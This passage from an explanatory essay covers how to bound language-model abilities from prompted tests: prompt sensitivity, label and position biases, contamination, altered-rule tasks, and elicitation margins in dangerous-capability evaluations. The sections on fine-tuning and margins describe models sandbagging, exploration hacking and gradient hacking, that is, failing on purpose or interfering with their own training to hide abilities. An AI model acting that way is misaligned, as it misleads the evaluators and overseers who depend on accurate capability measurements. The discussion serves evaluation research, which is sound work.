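Curie scored 5.4 points higher with the plain layout and no examples than with ten examples in OpenAI's style. Adding one example to the plain layout lowered the score. Reynolds and McDonell found from the output that GPT-3 was treating the example as part of a continuing story, so the example's subject matter appeared in the next translation.

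These results cover only one language pair, and the smaller Babbage model gave a less clear result, scoring 23.5 with the plain layout and no examples and 25.1 with ten examples in OpenAI's style. OpenAI's published score for the 13-billion-parameter model with 64 examples, 38.3, was also higher than any in the table. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't run 64 examples through OpenAI's interface, and their reproductions scored below OpenAI's published results for reasons they couldn't identify. The experiment shows that a tester could add ten correct examples and still underestimate the model by more than five points, but it doesn't show that examples are useless.

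List sorting is a more awkward case for the view. In 2021 the pseudonymous researcher Janus reported that GPT-3 sorted lists badly from examples. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* recounts that GPT-3 did better when the prompt looked like an online tutorial for Python's list.sort() function. In *Evaluate Codex accuracy on random list sorting task*, Aivean (2021) used a prompt of this type on Codex, OpenAI's programming model. The prompt included an explanation that calling the function puts the smallest integer first and the largest last, which is just what "sort" means.

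A later attempt to repeat the finding used davinci-002, a base model that OpenAI released in 2023. It sorted about 25% of ten-item lists correctly with 32 examples and about 60% with none. The 60% was the same with or without the Python wording, so the examples lowered accuracy and the wording didn't raise it. On lists of five, davinci-002 did very well with every prompt. Mixtral 8x7B, a stronger base model from the same year, showed no meaningful difference between prompts at any list length. Perhaps strong enough models need little help to show simple abilities. If so, failure on a simple task would be better evidence that they lack the ability than it was for GPT-3. However, in 2026 Pushkin and colleagues still found that examples could lower the scores of models tuned for reasoning.

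The third case is BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. The examples in the standard prompts included only answers. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022), Suzgun and colleagues added written reasoning to the examples, and Google's PaLM beat the average human rater on 10 of the 23 tasks.

One task, Web of Lies, gives a chain of statements about who is telling the truth and asks whether the last person is. With answer-only examples, PaLM scored about 50% at every size, no better than guessing. When the examples included reasoning, the score rose from about 45% for the smallest version to about 100% for the largest. The answer-only scores therefore missed an ability that improved with model size.

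Written reasoning in the prompt shows the model a procedure, so the prompt may be teaching the task. But the small versions stayed near chance with the same demonstrations, so the demonstrations weren't enough without something that only the larger models had.

### Can any failure count against an ability?

Critics object that this view makes claims about a model's abilities unfalsifiable, because a defender can always blame the prompt for a failure. Someone could say that GPT-2 can prove deep theorems and that nobody has found the right prompt yet.

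In the discussion under *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, one commenter tried rictic's prompt on 14 questions and found that GPT-3 called sensible ones nonsense, such as who Warren Harding's great-grandparents were. Someone replied that the sampling was at fault, and reported a run of most of the same questions with settings that generated 20 answers and kept the most likely one. The answers were much better, though GPT-3 now rejected a sensible question about fitting elephants into a Tesla. The person who replied concluded that GPT-3 had the capability. The second run was evidence for that conclusion, but if it had gone badly, there would still have been other settings to try.

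The maxim that a few-shot failure cannot show an ability is absent is a rule about what follows from a failed test. The objection is right that no finite number of failures can refute the claim that some prompt works, but the maxim doesn't make that claim. It is also no reason to believe in an ability that no prompt has yet brought out, so it is a mistake to conclude from it that the ability is probably there.

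One reply is to restrict the claim to reasonable prompts, as Greenblatt and colleagues do, which keeps it from becoming trivial. For instance, if a prompt walks GPT-3 through every step of a sorting algorithm on one list, GPT-3 will carry out the steps on another, but that success depends heavily on the procedure in the prompt. The restricted claim still can't be falsified, because there are endlessly many reasonable prompts. People will also disagree about whether some prompts are reasonable. Telling a model that some questions are nonsense doesn't supply the answers, as a dictionary might, but it does remove much of the difficulty.

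A bound works better when it states the search effort behind it. For example, someone could refute the claim "Nobody who tries fifty prompts that give this model room to reason will get it above 10%" by trying another fifty. Some evaluators accept only bounds of this kind. The stated effort has to include everything that went into the search. Perez, Kiela and Cho point out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that researchers often tune their prompts on many labeled examples that never appear in the prompt. If a search uses a thousand labeled examples to choose a five-example prompt, the stated effort has to include those thousand examples.

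A few-shot failure can be evidence that an ability is absent without proving it, and the evidence is stronger the more often a good prompt would have worked if the model had the ability. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and that any competent prompt would bring it out 70% of the time if it were there. One failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability to 23%, and three independent failures lower it to under 3%.

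The three prompts may not be independent. They might all demand a bare answer, or the model might be sandbagging, and then they would all fail together. If there is a 20% chance of some such shared cause when the ability is present, the probability that the ability is present never falls below one in six, however many similar prompts the tester tries. Trying fifty rewordings is therefore less informative than trying a few prompts that differ in format, examples and room to reason. A prompt that has already worked on a similar model is better still, because the prompt itself can't be useless. PaLM's smallest version failed Web of Lies with a prompt that raised the largest version's score to about 100%. That failure is much stronger evidence that the small model lacks the ability than the flat scores from answer-only prompts were.

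Gwern treats some failures as informative too. He asked critics of GPT-3 to check their prompts and settings and look at where the answers went wrong before concluding that language models would never solve a problem. When he tested GPT-3 on parity, which asks whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones, he looked at the probabilities behind its answers. They stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added, with no sign that GPT-3 was learning. A wrong answer gets the same score whether the model gave it a probability of 49% or 1%, but a steady 50:50 makes it less likely that the model was close to succeeding and produced the wrong answer by chance. It doesn't rule out a bad prompt format or too little room to reason, and a model trained to hide the ability could produce the same probabilities.

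## The view that a few-shot success may be pattern completion

Some researchers also doubt the other part of Gwern's slogan, that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge. They accept that a model can score 80% on a set of film reviews, but question whether this shows that it can judge sentiment. The model might get most of the reviews right by a rule that has little to do with sentiment, in which case the score isn't a lower bound on that skill.

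Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on reasoning from generalizations that allow exceptions, such as "Birds fly". Given that Tweety is a bird, it is reasonable to infer that Tweety flies, and to withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Several models did well, but most either struggled to distinguish these inferences from strict deductions or read "Birds fly" as "All birds fly". A model that reads it as "All birds fly" still gets the basic Tweety question right, so a correct answer to that question doesn't show that the model understands exceptions.

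### How a constant answer scores 80%

Suppose a sentiment test has 100 film reviews, of which 80 are positive. A program that always answers "positive" scores 80% without reading any of them. On a set with 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, it scores 50%.

More generally, let a be the share of positive reviews that a model labels correctly and b the share of negative ones. On the unbalanced set,

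accuracy = 0.8a + 0.2b

and on the balanced set it is (a + b)/2. Three very different models score 80% on the unbalanced set:

| Model | a | b | Unbalanced set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "positive" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 80% | 50% |
| Equally good on both kinds | 0.80 | 0.80 | 80% | 80% |
| Never misses a negative review | 0.75 | 1.00 | 80% | 87.5% |

So the raw score of 80% is compatible with no skill at all, and also with more skill than the number suggests.

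### Biases that come from the prompt

Few-shot prompts can bias a real model toward giving the same answer whatever the input. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labeled film reviews and tested it on a balanced set. The model favored whichever label was more common in the examples (majority label bias) and whichever came last (recency bias). Recency bias could outweigh majority label bias. With three positive examples followed by a negative one, the model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time.

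A model whose answers are that lopsided can't score much above 60% on a balanced set, because it must mislabel at least 40 of every 50 positive reviews. On a mostly negative set, the same bias would look like skill. A program that labeled a random 90% of reviews "Negative" would score 82% if 90% of the reviews were negative.

GPT-3 also tended to give answers that were common in its training text. On a balanced test with 14 topics, it answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

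Zhao and colleagues measured these biases by replacing the review with a content-free input, such as "N/A". Since "N/A" expresses no sentiment, an unbiased model should give each label 50%. With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. Their correction divides each label's probability by its content-free probability and picks the label with the larger result. If the model gives a review 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative", the corrected values are 0.60/0.618 ≈ 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 ≈ 1.05, so the answer changes to "Negative". With this correction, a review is labeled positive only if the model gives "Positive" more than 61.8%.

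The correction raised the small GPT-3's average accuracy with eight examples from 54.0% to 82.0%. This counts against the skeptics' view, because the model had an ability that its biased answers had obscured. On a balanced test, any rule that ignores the review scores only at chance, so answer bias usually makes a score too low. It inflates a score only when the test's correct answers are skewed in the same direction as the model's answers.

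Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, found the same thing in newer open models. They gave the base model Llama-3.1-8B two examples and then yes-or-no reading questions, half of which had the answer yes. It scored 59.0%, where guessing would score about 50%. Their measure of bias implies that it gave one of the two answers about 91% of the time. The highest possible score with such lopsided answers is about 59%, so the model must have been right nearly every time it gave the rarer answer. Removing the bias raised its score by 28.9 points.

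Larger recent models have less of this problem, but they still have it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran MMLU's four-option questions four times, with the right answer always at A in the first run, always at B in the second, and so on. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst position, with extended reasoning switched off.

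| Model | No examples | Five examples | No examples, asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Adding examples made the gap much wider for Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues suggest that the examples may be biased, for instance if their correct answers are unevenly spread over the four letters. GPT-5.2's gap barely changed with answer-only examples, but it grew to 8.1 points when the five examples included reasoning.

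### Copying and remembering

A model can also earn points by copying an example's answer, which will often be right if the test item resembles that example. When Zhao and colleagues gave the small GPT-3 four examples of factual statements to complete, such as where a person was born, it repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although only 24.7% of the items had one of those answers. At least a quarter of its answers were therefore wrong repeats. Other repeats were right, and they could account for part of its rise in accuracy from 14.0% with no examples to 35.8% with four.

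Inputs can be similar in ways unrelated to meaning, such as length. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Schoch and Ji that models can learn from a prompt to associate labels with the length of the inputs. If the positive reviews in a dataset tend to be longer, a model that learned this association would appear to be judging sentiment.

Contamination is a different problem, in which the test items, often with their answers, were in the model's training data. The model may then recall an answer that it couldn't have worked out. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates a definition from Zhang and colleagues (2023) that separates the two. For a test item x,

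mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

where the averages are over many training runs on random subsets of the data. If 90% of the models trained with an item get it right, and 30% of the others do, mem(x) is 0.6 and most of the success comes from having seen the item. If both figures are 90%, mem(x) is zero. So contamination doesn't automatically make a success hollow, because the model might have solved the item anyway. But nobody can train a frontier model dozens of times to find out, so testers need cheaper methods.

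### Changing the rules of a familiar task

A method that takes less work is to change a task so that remembered answers are wrong but the reasoning stays the same. Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this for 11 tasks with four models, including GPT-4, in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). One task was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. In base 9, 25 + 36 is 62, because five plus six makes one nine with two left over.

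A model might fail simply because it hasn't understood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check. For addition, they asked for the next whole number after a given one, which requires knowing when to carry. GPT-4 got 90% of these right in base 9 and at least that many in every other base. Its accuracy at addition was as follows:

| Prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
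|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, direct answer | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| No examples, step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 16 examples, step by step | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 scored perfectly on addition in base 10 but 23.4% in base 9, far below what one would expect from a model with a general skill of column addition.

Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether short chess openings were legal, then swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops and asked again. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though it answered every question about the new starting squares correctly.

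GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rare. That looks like an effect of familiarity. Wu and colleagues concede that the new tasks may also be harder, since sums in base 9 tend to have more digits and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol, but difficulty doesn't explain the whole pattern.

A deeper problem is that this method treats failure on one task as evidence that success on another doesn't reflect a general skill, but the prompt may have caused the failure. Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's base-9 score by about 50 points, so the prompt without examples had badly understated what it could do. The gain leveled off as more examples were added, and Wu and colleagues think it unlikely that any prompt would completely close the gap between the base-9 and base-10 scores, though they say nobody can rule it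 out. A low base-9 score is therefore a reason to doubt that the base-10 score reflects a general skill, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 lacked one.

### Newer models under altered rules

Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), in *Absurd World*, used a much easier task so that difficulty would not confound the result. A model reads commentary on a soccer shootout with five shots per side and names the winner. In altered versions, a miss might earn the point instead of a hit, or the players might shoot a net into a ball. They tested 14 models on the ordinary game and six altered ones, with 100 prompts for each combination of model and game.

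The altered rule scores misses instead of hits, which are no harder to count. Each side takes five shots, so the side with more hits has fewer misses, and a model that used the ordinary soccer rule would name the wrong side in every match except ties, which make up about 25% of random matches. With no examples in the prompt, the models averaged 90.7% on this version and 96.4% on the ordinary game, so most of them must have been following the stated rule most of the time. The two models built for reasoning got everything right in all seven versions.

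Adding three solved examples lowered the average over all versions from 94.6% to 81.8%. On the version where misses score, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 100% to 88%, and Gemma-2-27B, a model from 2024, fell from 48% to 7%. Qwen-2.5-72B rose from 96% to 100%.

The experiment doesn't establish that the examples led the models to complete a pattern instead of applying the rules. The questions in the few-shot test came from the half of the prompts that the fewest models had answered correctly, so they were harder to begin with. Accuracy also fell on ordinary soccer, from 96.4% to 84.6%, nearly as much as on the altered games. Albright and colleagues say they don't know the cause, and suggest that the models may have been unfamiliar with this style of prompt.

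The best comparison for a 2026 model from a leading developer comes from *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026). They took 100 Wikipedia passages on famous subjects, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten fictitious versions of every passage. These versions replace the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, under rules that keep totals adding up and events in order. A model can answer from the passage in both cases, but it can also use memorized facts only when the passage is real.

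Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.67% on the real passages and 92.30% on the fictitious ones, a statistically significant drop that amounts to 1.78 times as many errors. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the passage, Sonnet scored 7.8 points lower, and all nine models in the study did significantly worse.

Familiarity still inflates scores in 2026. But the models don't seem to have been skipping the passage and reciting facts. If they had, their wrong answers about fictitious passages should often have been the real-world answers. This happened in only 2.0% of Sonnet's failures on those reasoning questions, and the rate ranged from 1.0% to 3.2% across the nine models. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that memory helps in some less direct way, which they haven't identified. Sonnet's score of 92.30% is the better lower bound on its ability to reason from an unfamiliar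 document, and it is only about three points below the score that memory inflated.

### When completing the pattern takes the skill

Defenders of few-shot scores reply that "pattern completion" stops being a criticism once the pattern is hard enough. Two-digit numbers form only 8,100 ordered pairs, and a model could have seen the sums of most of them in training. But there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any training set could hold. A model that reliably completes the pattern for new ten-digit pairs must be carrying out some procedure that gives the right sums, and it's hard to see what more "being able to add" would require.

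GPT-4's results suggest that a model can do some reasoning and some reciting. When it was prompted to work step by step without examples, its accuracy fell as the numbers grew from two digits to four, from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues read the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorization. They also found that the easier versions of a task were usually easier under the altered rules too, and that models that scored better under the ordinary rules usually scored better under the altered ones. They conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, and that ordinary test scores still have some value.

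The reply holds for the limited claim that success on varied items the model hasn't seen is a lower bound on its ability with that kind of item. The base-10 score was a good bound for addition in base 10, and became misleading only when someone took it to cover addition in general.

Testers have several ways to get from a raw score to a bound of this sort:

- Balance the answers in the test set, and report accuracy separately for each answer. If balancing is impossible, compare the model with a program that always gives the most common answer.
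- Change the order and the labels of the examples, and move the right option through every position. A strict tester can count a question as correct only if the model gets it right in all four positions. A model that always answers A then scores 0% instead of 25%.
- Estimate the model's answer bias and correct for it, but check the correction. Bhatt and Ivanova found that the content-free method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores on MMLU subjects by 9.5 to 14.0 points and made its answers more lopsided. Their own method, which subtracts each option's average score on 100 labeled questions, changed the MMLU scores by less than a point.
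- Remove test items that closely resemble the examples. It also helps to run a crude program that copies the answer of the most similar example, since a model that can't beat it has shown very little.
- Write new items after the model's training data ends, or generate them from templates as Tighidet and colleagues did.
- Alter the rules, and include a comprehension check. This is the control to use when the claim is about a general skill.

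The score also has to be corrected for guessing. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 fresh, balanced reviews correctly. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 71% to 87%. If the model judges a share k of the reviews and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/2. Setting this equal to the interval's lower end, 71%, gives k = 42%. This is a crude description of how the model produces its answers, but it gives a cautious lower bound of 42% on the share it judges, compared with a raw score of 80%.

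## The view that only a bound for a stated effort is possible

Balanced answers and fresh questions make a lower bound more reliable, but someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how well it could perform at most. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, notes that evaluations often aim at an upper bound. No series of tests can establish one outright, so most people who test for dangerous abilities ask the narrower question of how well someone with a given kind of access, level of skill and budget could get the model to perform. They measure as much of this as they can and add a margin for the rest.

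### The claim in symbols

Let E be a set of elicitation methods, such as rewriting prompts, adding tools, and fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. Let c(e) be the cost of method e, and s(M, e) the score that model M gets after someone applies it. For a budget B, the testers want to know

U(E, B) = max s(M, e) over all e in E with c(e) ≤ B

They can't try everything in E either. If ŝ is the best score they reached within the budget, they claim that

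U(E, B) ≤ ŝ + m

where m is the safety margin. The claim is true if m is at least as large as the elicitation gap for that effort. With ŝ = 22% and m = 10 points, they are claiming that nobody with those methods and that budget will get the model above 32%. A second team that stays within the budget and reaches 40% proves them wrong.

Adding methods to E or money to B can raise U but never lower it. The testers can make a decision about release without knowing U exactly, as long as ŝ + m falls below the score at which they would consider the model dangerous.

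### Why fine-tuning is at the center of the effort

A few-shot test can't correct a model that is sandbagging, or failing on purpose, because a wrong answer leaves the weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning on the task makes the right answers more probable with every training step, which should remove both sandbagging and ordinary confusion about the format.

Reinforcement learning provides a weaker guarantee because it can reward only what the model produces, and a model may never produce a successful solution. When a model avoids successful solutions deliberately, researchers call it exploration hacking. Testers can first train the model on human demonstrations so that it produces some successes to reward. However, they often choose reinforcement learning for tasks where people can recognize a good solution but can't write one to use as a demonstration.

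Exploration hacking can't block supervised fine-tuning, because the testers choose the examples. According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger cites gradient hacking as the main reason supervised fine-tuning might still fail. Gradient hacking, in which a model strategically interferes with its own learning, would probably require detailed knowledge of how training changes the model's weights, which makes it much harder than giving a wrong answer on purpose.

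Redwood Research is more worried about ordinary failures. A model might do best with strategies no human would use, and training it to imitate people would miss them. In the arcade game Qbert, an automated search found a bug that gives enormous scores. Training on expert human play would probably never have revealed it. The testers may also have too few demonstrations for the training to work. A low score after fine-tuning on 500 human solutions is therefore good evidence of what someone with similar data could get the model to do, but much weaker evidence of what someone who can do a long run of reinforcement learning could achieve.

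Fine-tuning also requires access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send queries and read the outputs. White-box access includes the weights and internal computations, so auditors can also fine-tune the model and study how it works. If the people of concern could download or steal the weights, they could use methods that an auditor with only black-box access could not try, and the margin has to allow for those methods.

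### How large a margin

Adding ten points to a score is arbitrary unless something justifies the ten. In 2023, few researchers had compared the gains from different methods, partly because benchmarks use different scales. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Their definition has four steps:

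1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C.
2. Apply the method to that model and measure its new performance, p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ needed to train a model that reaches p* without the method.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

A gain of 5 means that the method improved the score as much as training with five times the compute would have. Most of the surveyed methods had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. The table gives some of these estimates.

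| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks; lower elsewhere | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Fine-tuning to use a search engine, calculator and other tools | Over 20 on factual, math and date questions | About 0.1% | 1 |
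| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | Over 26 on a math benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | About 0.31% | 1 |

Davidson and colleagues calculated many of their figures as lower bounds from other researchers' results, and ran no experiments of their own. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model with a trained checker beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain from the checker was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

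In other cases they interpolated between the scores of two models. On one math test, a model with roughly 200 times the compute scored 72% instead of 52%, and a better way of training the checker added 8 points. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, those 8 points are equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8. The same calculation in reverse converts a compute factor into a margin in points, so on that test a factor of 5 would add about 6 points and a factor of 20 about 11. The conversion is different for every test, because some scores rise much faster with compute than others.

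A developer can use a margin of this kind to set what Davidson and colleagues call a safety buffer. The developer would introduce protective measures while the measured ability was still below the level it considered hazardous, so that it was prepared for later improvements.

Using the 2023 figures today risks counting gains twice. Few-shot prompting and chain of thought add nothing to the margin if the tester already used them to obtain ŝ. Post-training also teaches current models to reason step by step and often to use tools, so the starting score already includes much of what the survey measured. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, still compares the gains from elicitation to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, which matches the survey's range.

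The survey probably overstates what a typical new method adds, since researchers mostly publish methods that worked. It can also understate the largest gains. A log-linear estimate for one math model gave a gain of 1,200,000 from fine-tuning plus majority voting, where the model answers many times and submits its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and aren't highly confident in any single figure. A factor of 20 is a reasonable working margin for a model that has had little elicitation, but the survey doesn't show that 20 is enough.

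### Turning failures into an estimate

METR (2024) proposed another way to allow for elicitation work that nobody has done yet. Under its guidelines, testers develop their methods on one set of tasks, the dev suite, and keep a separate test suite for the final score. They give the model basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, along with the best scaffold they have. Then they read the failures and judge which ones more effort would remove.

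METR calls a failure spurious if a little training or a small repair would fix it on nearly any task, as with refusals, formatting slips and bugs in the testing program. Testers must repair these failures or count the runs as successes. METR calls a failure real if it has no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Testers should try to remove real failures on the dev suite, but any that remain on the test suite count against the model. Tradeoffs fall between the two, because a fix for one task might hurt another. A model that checks every step may run out of its token allowance, but telling it to check less would cause mistakes elsewhere. Testers can either repair tradeoffs as they would spurious failures, or work on them in the dev suite and accept those that remain.

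Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 tasks, and 15 of its 80 failures are refusals. Counting the refusals as successes gives 35%. This estimate is generous because the model would probably have failed some of those tasks if it had tried them.

The weak point is the judgment about which failures count as real. METR acknowledges that real failures can come from a scaffold that is too simple as well as from a missing ability, so calling a failure real means only that the testers see no easy fix. METR described its recommendations as reasoned guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

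At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their margin is large enough. METR recommends checking both declarations by asking another team to beat the score and comparing the projection with what agents later achieve. It also suggests trying the procedure on a password-locked model, whose ability the testers know in advance.

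METR published its comparison of GPT-4 versions as research that could help set the margin. Better tools and prompts had raised the post-trained model's success rate by 8 points, so a 10-point margin would have covered that gain, but not the 25-point gap between the base and post-trained models. However, a margin wide enough for every case would flag many harmless models, and METR designed its example evaluation protocol to avoid being overly conservative.

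### What institutes and the EU expect

The AI Security Institute's protocol is a checklist that its researchers use when they test for abilities relevant to cyberattacks, autonomous operation and crime. They set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures and aim to try every prompting technique that might help. They also record what didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat it. The institute considers how malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power, which amounts to choosing E and B in the notation above. A novice may manage only simple prompts, while a well-funded group could run many copies of a model that criticize one another's work.

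*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives independent testers similar advice. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The guide defines elicitation more broadly than a search for maximum performance, because a company choosing a customer-service model needs to know how it will perform in ordinary use. For testers who do want an upper bound, the guide recommends adjusting the prompts over successive runs and recording every change.

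The guide also recommends strictly dividing the questions, with two to five for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. This keeps testers from mistaking a lucky prompt for a good one, but it makes the final measurement less precise. If testers reserve a quarter of 200 questions for the final score and the model gets all 50 wrong, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is about 7%, compared with 1.9% if it gets all 200 wrong. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a large question set needs a smaller share for tuning.

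The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the code is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it commit to using state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out systemic risk. That exception arguably allows a low-effort test, perhaps even a few-shot one, if a model is so weak that no plausible margin would bring it near a dangerous level.

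The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the code's rules on elicitation. Signatories must minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model during tests. Their methods must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the model's expected use. The code's examples include fine-tuning, tools, scaffolds, prompt engineering and changing how much computation the model uses while answering. These rules are close to a legal version of U(E, B) in which the likely misuser determines E and B.

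Developers' testing methods vary by subject. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic reported flexible token limits in its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and results over five attempts in some of its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk tests. METR's (2025) sample framework for developers combines state-of-the-art elicitation with "appropriate safety margins" and sets trigger points for lighter and fuller evaluations, so that testing continues as a model develops. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of ability that call for stronger protection. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

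### OpenAI's worst-case estimate

In 2025, OpenAI used that framework to decide whether to release gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can now download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The effort they stated was that of an adversary with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, relevant data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed that this adversary could not train a comparable model from scratch.

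On one set of written biology questions, the ordinary gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. A tester who took the zero as a measure of ability would have badly underestimated the model, though a quick look at its responses would have shown that it was refusing.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that it had placed below the High level. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. In external tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, the two scored about equally on average. In cybersecurity, fine-tuning improved results on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. Other methods, including supervised fine-tuning and choosing among several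 proposed actions, added no more than four points.

These small cyber gains suggest that a heavily post-trained model can have less room for improvement than one might expect from the 2023 survey. Wallace and colleagues attribute the result partly to gpt-oss's existing training as an agent and partly to the fact that it never refused the cyber tasks in the first place. But they also estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional set with 367 attempts per challenge, so a bound for someone with one attempt would be far too low for someone who can keep trying unnoticed.

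They also concede that they may have undershot the maximum. Their training data was small and covered only some of the relevant skills, their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't try further pre-training. The result is good evidence of what a team like OpenAI's could do with those methods in 2025. It is weaker evidence of what a team with better data could do, and the paper doesn't derive a numerical margin for that case.

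### One model, two harnesses

The results of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a current model's score can depend on the set-up. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. It is an agent test rather than a few-shot test, and it needs a harness, the program that passes each state of the game to the model and carries out the model's moves.

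ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses on the same day. In the Standard harness, the model decides what to write in the notes it carries through a game. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations to fit the model's context window.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
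|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The best score rose from 62.7% with the Standard harness to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. A tester who used only the Standard harness and added a 20-point margin would have set the bound 17 points too low for anyone using the Provider Adapter. A bigger budget would not have exposed the error, because the Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every level of reasoning effort. The tester therefore has to state which methods are in E as well as the dollar value of B.

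The gain also came from methods that were already known. OpenAI had reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining reasoning and compressing conversations tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so by September a careful tester had good reason to include both settings.

ARC Prize defends keeping both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests how well a model works with features its developer designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is meaningless. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, although Sol's figure came from the Standard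 harness. For an upper bound on what Astra's users can achieve, Astra's higher score is the better starting point.

### Methods that nobody has invented yet

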